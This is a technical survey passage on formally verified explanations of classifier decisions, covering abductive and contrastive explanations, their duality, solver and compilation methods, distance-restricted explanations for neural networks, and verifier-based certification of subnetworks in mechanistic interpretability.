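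In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply a verifier to parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They want to bound how much a more interpretable replacement for a layer can differ from the original when the text is rephrased. Verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model, and bounds that pass through several attention layers often become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a separate input region for each layer from the values that sampled paraphrases produce there. Each proof holds for its region, but there is no proof that the region contains everything the earlier layers can output.

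They propose to close this gap by proving that the outputs of each block of layers fit into the input box of the next. If this worked for every pair of neighbouring blocks, the separate proofs would combine into one for the whole model. So far the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Enlarging them makes the bounds looser, so the model may need retraining to keep its outputs within tighter limits.

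Better bounds would not help when the property is false. Ladner and Althoff paraphrased text by replacing a single word with a synonym, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of these paraphrases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, but the definition of robustness does not distinguish them from errors.

In *ZonoGPT* (September 2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen aim to improve how sets of values are represented in large GPT models. Most current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than GPT-2. A robustness proof for one prompt would also cover only the next-token prediction. To cover a whole answer, the verifier would have to follow every token that the model might generate and feed back into its input.

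### Behaviour without a formal specification

Even a verifier that could handle the largest language models would need a precise description of the forbidden outputs. For collision avoidance, that description is a comparison of five scores, but nobody has an equally precise definition of harmful medical advice. Whether a dose is dangerous depends on the patient, the rest of the conversation and medical facts that are not in the network's input. The safeNLP benchmark replaces this question with one about a classifier's output. A verifier can answer that question, but the classifier may be wrong about which sentences are harmful.

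A developer could use a second network to judge the language model's answers and try to prove that the judge never rejects one. But the judge may accept bad answers, so the proof wouldn't guarantee that the answers are good. Searching for a counterexample would also tend to find unnatural inputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the developer would learn little from these about ordinary use.

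Some requirements for language models have exact definitions, for instance that an output is valid JSON or that a program never requests a certain file. For these, constraining the output during generation, or checking it before anything acts on it, is usually simpler than proving in advance that the model will always comply.

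## Logical explanations of a single decision

Explaining a single decision only requires checking whether the prediction would stay the same if some features changed, so unlike verifying a network, it doesn't require anyone to specify which outputs are forbidden. The applicant with all four features true may want to know which features guaranteed her admission, or which would have had to be different for the college to reject her.

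### Why, and why not

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, defines both kinds of explanation for a classifier κ and an input v. A set X of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on X gets the same prediction:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v).

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature from it. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set Y of features that can change the prediction while all others keep their values:

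∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

For the all-true applicant, E and W together are sufficient, because they make the admissions rule E ∧ (¬F ∨ W ∨ G) true whatever F and G are. Neither is sufficient alone, so {E, W} is an AXp. The only other AXp is {E, G}. The CXps are {E} and {W, G}. She would have been rejected if she had failed the exam or, because she is a first-time applicant, if she had neither experience nor high grades. Lacking only one of those two would not have changed the decision.

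The AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, meaning that each AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp and none of its proper subsets does. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing them keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary. This holds exactly when the other features do not include a whole CXp, which means that S contains at least one feature from every CXp. The AXps are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

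Reiter proved a similar duality in 1987 for diagnosing faulty devices. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) connects the two by treating each feature as a component that either keeps its value or behaves abnormally.

### Finding one explanation

A simple algorithm finds an AXp by deletion. It starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver searches for an input with a different prediction. If it finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again, and otherwise the feature stays free. With the order E, F, W, G, the steps are:

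| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Input with a changed prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F, W, G | E false | E stays fixed |
| F | E, W, G | None | F stays free |
| W | E, G | None | W stays free |
| G | E | F true, W and G false | G stays fixed |

The result is {E, G}. If the algorithm tries G before W, it finds {E, W} instead. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the prediction, so E, once found indispensable, remains so.

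A similar pass in the other direction finds a CXp. It starts with all features free and fixes each one in turn, provided that some input still has a different prediction. With the same feature order, it can fix E and F but must leave W and G free, so the CXp is {W, G}.

Both searches are instances of an older problem, finding out why a set of constraints has no solution. Here the hard constraint is the formula for a rejection, ¬E ∨ (F ∧ ¬W ∧ ¬G), and the four soft constraints are the applicant's values E, F, W and G. Together they are unsatisfiable, because the classifier admits her. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a minimal set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard one, such as {E, W}. A minimal correction subset is a minimal set of soft constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, such as {E}. These are exactly the AXps and CXps, respectively, so researchers could reuse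 existing programs for extracting such subsets.

### Listing all of them

*Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) adapts the MARCO algorithm to list every explanation. The algorithm uses a second formula with one variable per feature, whose solutions are the sets of features still worth testing. If a proposed set is sufficient, the deletion algorithm shrinks it to an AXp, and a new clause rules out all sets that contain this AXp. If the set is not sufficient, the features outside it include a CXp, and a new clause requires later sets to contain at least one feature from this CXp.

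| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Condition on later sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | CXp {W, G} | Contain W or G |
| {W} | No | CXp {E} | Contain E |
| {E, W} | Yes | AXp {E, W} | Do not contain both E and W |
| {E, G} | Yes | AXp {E, G} | Do not contain both E and G |

No set meets all four conditions, so the list is complete. The algorithm needs one SAT call per explanation to propose a set, and a final call to find that no sets are left. Checking whether a set is sufficient takes further computation, and how much depends on the model.

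### Solver calls or compilation

Two groups arrived at AXps independently. In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed explanations based on prime implicants. An implicant of a formula is a combination of literals that guarantees that the formula is true, and it is prime if none of its literals can be dropped. The admissions rule has three prime implicants: E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ W and E ∧ G. The all-true applicant satisfies the last two, which are her AXps with the feature values written out. In early 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva started from logic-based abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. Their definition is equivalent, but the two groups compute the explanations differently.

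Shih, Choi and Darwiche compile the classifier into a circuit before explaining any decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva encode the model as a formula and call a SAT or SMT solver for each check, so they never need to compile the whole function. For compiled classifiers, Huang and colleagues prove that finding one AXp or CXp takes polynomial time if fixing variables, testing satisfiability and testing validity also take polynomial time. This result covers d-DNNF circuits, SDDs and OBDDs.

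In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) considers the main drawback of compilation to be that it only works for models of limited size. He helped found the rival approach, but compilers have run out of memory on small neural networks, which supports his view. Compilation does have the advantage that one circuit can represent all the reasons for a decision.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its AXps, each written as a conjunction of feature values. For the all-true applicant, it is (E ∧ W) ∨ (E ∧ G), which simplifies to E ∧ (W ∨ G). Unlike the admissions rule, it omits ¬F, because ¬F is false for her and so cannot be a reason for admitting her.

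They compute it from a decision diagram in two steps. Each test on a variable X has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), where μ and ν are the rest of the diagram when X is true and when X is false. The first step adds a third branch, μ ∧ ν, for inputs that succeed whichever value X has. The second step replaces every literal that is false for the applicant with the constant false. In the admissions diagram, the test on W is W ∨ (¬W ∧ G), and the added branch is G. Replacing ¬W with false leaves W ∨ G. Without the added branch, only W would be left, and the explanation based on grades would be lost. Repeating both steps for F and E gives E ∧ (W ∨ G).

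This takes time linear in the size of the diagram, even if the decision has exponentially many AXps. An earlier algorithm could miss some of them. For example, the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y, which covers only inputs that the other two already cover. An algorithm that looks only for enough implicants to cover the function may skip it, even though it is one of the two AXps when X, Y and Z are all true.

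The complete reason also contains the CXps as its two clauses, E and (W ∨ G). Falsifying either clause undermines the decision, so Darwiche calls CXps "necessary reasons". He defines them as the prime implicates of the complete reason, meaning the strongest clauses that follow from it. Marques-Silva points out that they are not prime implicates of the model, which is compatible with Darwiche's definition. The admissions rule itself does not imply W ∨ G, because some repeat applicants get in with neither.

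Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to give everyday statements an exact meaning. In their definition, a decision was made "because" of certain features only if those features form its only AXp. An applicant with E, F and G but no work experience was admitted because she passed the exam and has high grades. The all-true applicant has two AXps, so no such "because" statement is true of her actual admission, but she would have been admitted even without work experience, because she passed the exam and has high grades.

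### Decisions that depend on a protected feature

Suppose the college must not consider whether an applicant has applied before (feature F). Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. An applicant with only E true is admitted but would be rejected if F were true, so her admission is biased. Her only AXp is {E, F}, with E true and F false.

A decision is biased exactly when every AXp for it contains a protected feature. If some AXp contains none, its features guarantee the decision whatever values the protected features take, so the decision is not biased. Conversely, if the decision does not depend on the protected features, the other features are sufficient for it, so they include an AXp.

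The explanations of an unbiased decision can still show that the classifier is biased. An applicant with E and W true and F and G false has two AXps, {E, F} and {E, W}. This decision is unbiased because {E, W} does not contain F. But AXps are minimal, so F would not occur in one if it could never matter, and {E, F} therefore shows that the classifier would make a biased decision about some other applicant. The all-true applicant's AXps do not contain F, so her case alone would not have revealed the bias.

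This definition covers only direct dependence on a protected feature. A rule that required work experience and ignored F would pass the test, although it would exclude first-time applicants more often than others if they tend to have less experience.

### Which models are easy to explain

For some models, the deletion algorithm needs no solver. To check whether E and G are sufficient in the weighted-sum form of the admissions rule, 3E − F + W + G ≥ 3, we give the free features their least favourable values, F = 1 and W = 0. The total is 3, so the applicant still gets in. With only E fixed, the total can fall to 2, so E alone is not sufficient. The same check works for naive Bayes classifiers, which have the same form.

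The table summarises the complexity results that Marques-Silva reviews. In a monotone model, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class.

| Model | Finding one AXp | How to check whether a set is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Look for a path to another class that agrees with the fixed values |
| Monotone model | Polynomial time | Compare the predictions for the lowest and highest values of the free features |
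| Naive Bayes | Polynomial time | Give the free features their least favourable values |
| Random forest with majority vote | Computationally hard | SAT solver |
| Boosted trees | Computationally hard | SMT solver, later MaxSAT solver |
| Neural network | Computationally hard | SMT and similar solvers, for small networks only |

Finding all explanations can be harder than finding one. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find all contrastive explanations (CXps) in polynomial time. For naive Bayes, there may be exponentially many abductive explanations (AXps), but an algorithm can list them with only polynomial time between one and the next.

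"Computationally hard" refers to the worst case. According to Marques-Silva, careful encodings and MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many clauses as possible, have made it possible to explain fairly complex tree ensembles. But *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reported that the methods did not scale to neural networks in practice, and in 2026 Marques-Silva saw no observable improvement since the first experiments in 2019. Newer methods for neural networks guarantee the prediction only for inputs close to the given one.

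### Redundant paths in decision trees

The path from a decision tree's root to a decision can contain tests that do not matter. Many people nevertheless consider the tree its own explanation, since anybody can follow the path. The diagram for the admissions rule is also a decision tree, which tests E, F, W and G in that order. The all-true applicant's path shows that she passed the exam, is a first-time applicant and has work experience. Being a first-time applicant is irrelevant to her admission, and if anything counts against her. An applicant with high grades but no experience has a path of four tests, of which only E and G are needed.

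Marques-Silva reports that the number of redundant features on a path can be arbitrarily large. Redundant features also occur in trees learned from real data. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, trained a tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether they would recover well within six months. The tree was right for about 76% of the test patients. One patient's path had five conditions, concerning the eyes, the pupils, motor response and two age groups to which the patient did not belong, and the condition on the eyes was redundant.

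In 2026, Marques-Silva went further and called proposals to use interpretable models in place of complex ones "largely discredited". The redundancy results do not support so strong a claim. Every path is still a correct, sufficient explanation, even if it is longer than necessary, and removing the redundant tests takes polynomial time. For a sizable neural network, finding even one AXp may be infeasible.

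### Features with many values

An AXp fixes each of its features at one exact value, which can make the explanation too narrow. In Darwiche's decision tree for age and body mass index, the only AXp for a patient aged 42 with an index of 28 contains both features. Expressed in the tree's intervals, this AXp covers patients who are at least 40 and have an index from 27 up to 30. But the tree makes the same decision for any patient who is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

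Darwiche obtains such statements from what he calls the general reason, which can include several values of a feature as long as the patient's own value is one of them. Marques-Silva describes a similar extension called inflated explanations and notes that computing one is no harder, in complexity terms, than computing an ordinary AXp.

With more than two classes, a CXp may also lead to an unwanted class. Suppose a bank can approve a large loan, approve a small one or decline. An applicant who received a small loan wants to know how to get a large one, but a CXp might only show what would get the application declined. Darwiche's solution is to merge "small loan" and "declined" into one class before computing the explanation, so that the prediction can only change to "large loan".

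### When explanations are long or numerous

A person can understand an explanation with two features, but explaining a prediction from a model with hundreds of features may take far more. Marques-Silva concedes that AXps and CXps can be too large for a human decision-maker to understand. One remedy is to search for the smallest AXp instead of any minimal one. Another is to accept a set of features that preserves the prediction with high probability rather than with certainty.

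A single decision can also have an overwhelming number of explanations. Suppose the rule is (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₂₀ ∨ y₂₀), so that an input needs at least one feature from each of 20 pairs, and all 40 features are true. Each AXp picks one feature per pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. There are only 20 CXps, one for each pair, so a list of CXps is a far better summary.

A user can also ask about single features. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. For the all-true applicant, E is necessary, W and G are relevant, and F is irrelevant. Necessary features are easy to find, because each one is a CXp by itself. Relevance can be much harder to decide, because it involves searching over sets of features, with a proof for each set. Marques-Silva reports that, for random forests, refining a simplified version of the problem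 step by step is orders of magnitude faster than encoding the question directly.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The definition of an AXp covers all combinations of feature values, including impossible ones, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Gorji and Rubin illustrate the problem with the four courses of the computer science department. A student took probability and AI but neither logic nor knowledge representation, and a company's classifier selects her for an interview. Her AXp is that she took probability and AI but not logic. Probability is redundant here because nobody can take AI without probability.

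They remove this redundancy by leaving the classifier undefined on impossible inputs. They compute AXps for C → f instead of f, where f is the formula for a positive decision and C is the formula for the constraints. C → f is true for every impossible input, so no impossible input can be a counterexample to an explanation. The student's explanation becomes "AI but not logic". Using C ∧ f would treat impossible inputs as rejected, so the explanation would have to rule them all out and would be longer.

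Every AXp that ignores the constraints contains one that takes them into account, so including the constraints never makes the shortest explanation longer. For the patient with the head injury, it shrinks from four conditions to three. A patient belongs to exactly one of seven age groups, so "in group 1" can replace "not in group 6" and "not in group 7". Among inputs that needed at least three conditions, 44% needed five without the constraints, compared with 7% with them.

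The constraints can also allow more explanations. The four-condition explanation is still valid and applies to more patients than the three-condition one. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either without further assumptions about what the user wants.

The method works only if somebody can state the constraints. That is possible for age groups and course requirements but not for photographs. Darwiche gives the example of a 256-pixel image of a handwritten 0, in which three white pixels are an AXp of a small neural network's decision. The network classifies any image with these three white pixels as 0, even if the rest is noise. The explanation is short and correct, but readers learn little from it about how the network classifies real digits. There is no formula for "looks like a digit" that could exclude the noise. Researchers have proposed inferring constraints from data, but if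 an inferred constraint wrongly excludes a possible input, the guarantee no longer covers that input.

### What people want to know

Even a short explanation without impossible inputs may not help. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) that X had won, and added the rules of play as constraints. In one game, X had filled the top row. One explanation was that three particular squares were empty and O held the bottom right corner. This is sufficient because O could not have won with those squares empty, and a board with empty squares is not a draw, but most people would point to the three crosses in a row.

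*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other. Miller concludes that people ask why one thing happened and not another, and that complete explanations burden them too much. He also cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not" questions were common. These findings favour CXps over AXps, although Miller adds that the explainer first has to find out which alternative the person has in mind.

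The admissions example supports this preference. A first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither experience nor high grades is rejected. Her only AXp is {F, W, G}, which restates most of her application. Her CXps are {F}, {W} and {G}, and each is a possible route to admission. A CXp is minimal in the number of changes and does not take into account the effort they require, so the three differ greatly in usefulness. She can look for a job or try to improve her grades, but she cannot change the fact that this is her first application.

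User studies give mixed evidence on whether contrastive explanations help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) finds that, for software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, contrastive explanations are significantly shorter than full ones. It also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Participants given contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than those given ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. These studies concern the behaviour of agents and cars, so they are only indirect evidence about minimal sets of features. They also suggest testing preference and usefulness separately, because people may prefer explanations that help them less.

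## Using a verifier to explain neural networks

For a neural network, each check in the deletion algorithm is a verification problem that can take exponential time, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 checks. Marques-Silva saw no progress since 2019 on plain AXps, which hold for all possible inputs. Two papers from early 2026 do report faster methods, but only for networks with fewer than 100 hidden units.

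### Faster explanations that cover every input

Both papers start from the 2019 method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and calls a solver once for each feature.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tries interval bounds before calling the solver. In its toy network, freeing one of the two inputs leaves the predicted class with a score between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other class with a score between 0.4 and 1.0. The ranges do not overlap, so the explanation does not need that input. If the ranges overlap, the program calls the solver with the new bounds. These bounds often show that a unit is stable, so it no longer needs a 0-or-1 variable.

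The explanations are the same as before, so only the time matters. The table shows the total time in seconds for all the decisions explained.

| Data | Network | Decisions | Solver alone | With interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 60 features | 6 layers of 8 units | 21 | 17 | 32 |
| Digits, 64 features | 6 layers of 12 units | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 4 layers of 8 units | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
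| MNIST, 784 features | 6 layers of 8 units | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The method is slower on several small networks and up to 89% faster on larger ones. On the last network, the time spent in the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds must therefore have gone into computing bounds and rewriting constraints, so a more efficient implementation might save much more time.

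*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of a feature in half and checks each half separately. The prediction holds over the whole range exactly when it holds over both halves, and each half may be easier to check. For example, suppose a unit's total is −x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The total then ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. In the upper half of x₂'s range, where x₂ is at least 0.35, the total is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the solver has one fewer case to consider.

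Splitting k features gives 2ᵏ parts, so they split at most three features, chosen at random. On networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, three splits reduced the computation time by 40% on one data set and 37% on another, but increased it by 19% on a third. On networks with two hidden layers, splitting slowed the computation on all five data sets.

These are improvements, but an ordinary image classifier has thousands of units or more. Most research on larger networks therefore uses a different definition of an explanation.

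### Explanations that hold only near the input

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, require an explanation to hold only within a distance ε of the input v. A set X of features is then sufficient if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v).

A distance-restricted AXp is a minimal set of this kind. The deletion algorithm stays the same, but each step now checks whether the prediction can change when only the free features move, within the distance. This is a local robustness query, so existing neural network verifiers can answer it, and an input with m features needs at most m queries. Marques-Silva concludes that explaining a decision is then as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of features. Distance-restricted CXps have the same limit on x, and the explanations of each kind are still the minimal hitting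 sets of those of the other kind.

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features. The classifier returns 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only plain AXp contains all three features, because a large enough change to any one of them can change the prediction. If the changes to the three features can add up to at most 1, x₁ alone is sufficient, because with x₁ fixed at 1, the sum x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3, which is below the limit of 4.

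The result depends on the chosen distance. In this example, x₁ remains sufficient up to a distance of exactly 2. Just beyond that, raising x₂ or x₃ alone can push the sum above 4, so the explanation again needs all three features. CXps, in contrast, can get smaller as the distance grows. If small changes to two features alter the prediction only when made together, but a large change to either one is enough, a greater distance replaces one CXp of two features with two CXps of one feature each.

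In the admissions network, the weaker guarantee can leave out a feature that the decision depends on. One first-time applicant passed the exam and has a grade average of 0.9 but no work experience. Her plain AXp is {E, G}. If each feature can change by at most 0.3, her average can fall to 0.6, where the score s is still 0.1. The yes-or-no features cannot change at all, because switching between 0 and 1 is a change of 1. The network rejects nobody in this region, so her distance-restricted AXp is the empty set. This is correct, but it doesn't show that she could not have got in without the exam.

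The same limitation applies to images. With ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel outside the explanation can vary by 0.05 without affecting the decision, but turning it from black to white might still change the prediction. The explanation therefore shows why small changes cannot alter the prediction, but not why the network classifies the image as a 7. If the network is robust to every change within ε, the explanation is empty, and researchers usually leave such images out of their experiments.

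### VeriX and FAME

VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) computes distance-restricted AXps for neural networks by querying a verifier about one feature at a time. Its successor, VeriX+, uses binary search. It tries to free half of the remaining features with a single query and splits that half only if the query fails. This gives the same result as deleting features one by one in the same order, but usually needs fewer queries.

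Both programs use the verifier Marabou, which does not run on graphics processors, and their results depend on the order in which they try the features. For the all-true applicant, trying G before W gives a different AXp, and on images the order can strongly affect its size. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order would require knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

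Checking all the features in parallel does not avoid this problem. The all-true applicant is still admitted if we free only W or only G, but freeing both can change the decision. FAME therefore bounds the combined effect of freeing a group of features. For each rival class, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on the difference between the rival's score and the predicted class's score. Because this bound is linear in the input, each feature adds its own worst-case amount to it. A group is safe to free if, for every rival, these amounts add up to no more than the predicted class's lead.

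Suppose the predicted class leads one rival by 10 and another by 20, and freeing three features could cost it these amounts:

| Feature | Cost against the first rival | Cost against the second rival | Largest share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees feature 3, which has the smallest share in the last column, and then feature 1. Together they use 5 of the first lead and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would use 12 of the first lead, so it stays fixed. Finding the largest safe group is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with several rivals. However, this greedy method came close to the optimum in the experiments and was about ten times as fast for a single round.

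The linear bounds are loose if every feature can vary at once. FAME therefore computes them for regions in which only a limited number of features can differ from the original, and frees a group no larger than that number. It repeats this with new bounds until it finds no more features to free, then tests the remaining ones one at a time.

The resulting set of features is sufficient within the chosen distance because the bounds are sound. It may not be minimal, since the bounds may be too loose to show that some features can be removed. Boumazouza and colleagues call this set an abstract explanation. To make it minimal, they first search for counterexamples, which show that certain features must stay. This search can run in parallel, because a feature that must stay will still be needed after others are removed. VeriX+ then checks the remaining features.

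They compared the methods on MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.05, and on the ten most common traffic signs in the GTSRB data set, with ε = 0.01. The networks are small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units, and the convolutional ones have two layers of four filters followed by 20 units. Each entry gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

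| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME is faster on all four networks and produces smaller explanations on three of them. A set that isn't guaranteed to be minimal can be smaller than a minimal one, because the minimal sets for one decision can differ greatly in size. Even the smallest average explanation size, 114 of 784 pixels, is a lot for a person to interpret.

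Boumazouza and colleagues also explained the decisions of the residual network ResNet-2B on 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255. The network has five convolutional layers, and VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. As far as the researchers know, these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

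However, they report that the full procedure, which adds the one-by-one tests, freed only 241 pixels on average. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two figures cannot both be for the same images and settings, and they do not explain the difference. The average explanation contains about 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Both are more than half of the image, so the explanation does little to show which parts of the photograph matter. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the size mainly to loose bounds and expect tighter ones to help.

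### Separating what matters from what is unknown

A verifier with a time limit can fail to decide whether a feature can be left out of an explanation. Explanation methods usually keep such a feature, which preserves the guarantee but mixes features that matter with features the verifier could not decide. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows this effect on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, where the standard explanation covers a large part of the image.

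Their program, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups instead. Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can be freed without changing the prediction. Counterfactuals are features that, when freed, led to an input with a different prediction. Unknowns are features for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Fixing the last two groups guarantees the prediction within the chosen distance, and a reader can concentrate on the counterfactuals. With a complete verifier and no time limit, there are no unknowns and the result is an ordinary distance-restricted AXp.

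In a small example with nine features, the standard method returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier timed out on 7 and 9. FaVeX marks 7 as unknown and lets it vary in the later queries. This enlarges the region, and the verifier now finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The explanation then has four features instead of three, but only feature 7 is in doubt. For the digit image, the counterfactual pixels cover a small area and suggest how to redraw the digit as another.

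FaVeX also saves time by reusing the case splits from earlier queries, because consecutive queries differ in only a few features. De Palma and colleagues still consider exactly minimal explanations impractical beyond networks with tens of units. Even finding one counterexample can take too long for their largest networks.

### Certifying a part of the network

The same loop of removing something and checking the result can explain a network in terms of its internal parts instead of its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. One of its main tasks is to find a small set of units, filters or attention heads that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers call this subnetwork a circuit, but it is unrelated to logical and probabilistic circuits.

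To test a proposed subnetwork, researchers usually "patch" all other components, replacing their activations (output values) with constants such as zero or the average activation. They then compare the outputs of the subnetwork and the full network on a sample of inputs.

A sample can be misleading here too. In the admissions network, the proposed subnetwork is the direct connection from E to the score, with the hidden unit h set to zero. It gives every first-time applicant who passed the exam but has no work experience a score of 0.5, whereas the full network gives them G − 0.5, where G is the applicant's average. The two scores are equal for an applicant with a perfect average of 1, so a test on her alone would suggest that h does nothing. For an applicant with an average of 0.6, they differ by 0.4.

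*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to check whether a subnetwork's score stays close to the full network's across a whole region of inputs. Verifiers normally analyse one network, so the method places a copy of the subnetwork next to the full network and treats the pair as a single larger network. Both receive the same input, and the components outside the subnetwork are constants in the copy. The verifier looks for an input in the region that makes the two scores differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it proves that there is none, the subnetwork is input-robust. In the example, a tolerance of 0.2 holds for all averages from 0.8 to 1, but not for a region that includes 0.6.

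This check still depends on the constants, and a component may never have the value zero in normal use. A second property, patching robustness, therefore covers a range of replacement values. The subnetwork's input x now stays fixed, while the full network receives a separate input z, which can be anything in a region. The other components in the copy take the values they have in the full network for z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in the region, the copy's output stays within δ of the full network's output for x.

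To find a small subnetwork, the algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the property. The procedure closely resembles the deletion algorithm for features, but its result may not be minimal in the same sense.

### Four kinds of minimal subnetwork

Freeing fewer features can never make a prediction less certain. By contrast, adding a component to a faithful subnetwork can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is the exclusive or (XOR) of six components. Given two binary inputs x₁ and x₂, the components compute

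v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

where ⊕ means XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is x₂. A subnetwork is faithful if the XOR of its components is also x₂. The component v₁ is faithful by itself, but v₁ and v₂ together are not, and adding v₃ makes the subnetwork faithful again.

There are therefore several grades of minimality, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

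| Grade | Requirement | Example | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ | Without v₁, the rest cancel to 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | No two of the three give x₂ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | Neither is enough alone |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful subnetwork has fewer components | v₁ | It has only one component |

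The second example still contains unnecessary components, since removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful. Stronger grades generally take more work. For a network with n components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal subnetwork in a number of checks proportional to log n. Repeated passes through the components find a locally minimal subnetwork in up to about n² checks.

A single pass with n checks guarantees subset-minimality if adding components never breaks faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when the algorithm checks both kinds of robustness at once and two conditions are met. The region for the replacement values must include the region for the inputs, and the set of allowed activations must include every combination of some values from one input with the rest from another. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in a real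 network depend on one another, so many combinations never occur.

Under the same conditions, the duality between AXps and CXps has a counterpart for subnetworks. A blocking set is a set of components such that every faithful subnetwork contains at least one of them. The smallest hitting set of all blocking sets is therefore a cardinally minimal subnetwork. Searching only for blocking sets with up to three components still gives a lower bound on its size. In some runs, the one-pass algorithm found a subnetwork whose size equals this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful subnetwork exists.

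### Comparison with sampling

Hadad and colleagues ran the one-pass algorithm on four image data sets, including TaxiNet, which contains camera images from a taxiing aircraft. Most of the networks came from the verification competition, and the verifier was α,β-CROWN. A component was a single unit in the MNIST network and a convolutional filter in the others. One version of the algorithm tested each removal on sample inputs, and the other required a proof of input robustness. Both set the removed components to zero. The table shows averages across 100 subnetworks for each data set, and "robust" is the share of subnetworks that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

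| Data | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust | Sampling: time | Proof: components | Proof: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
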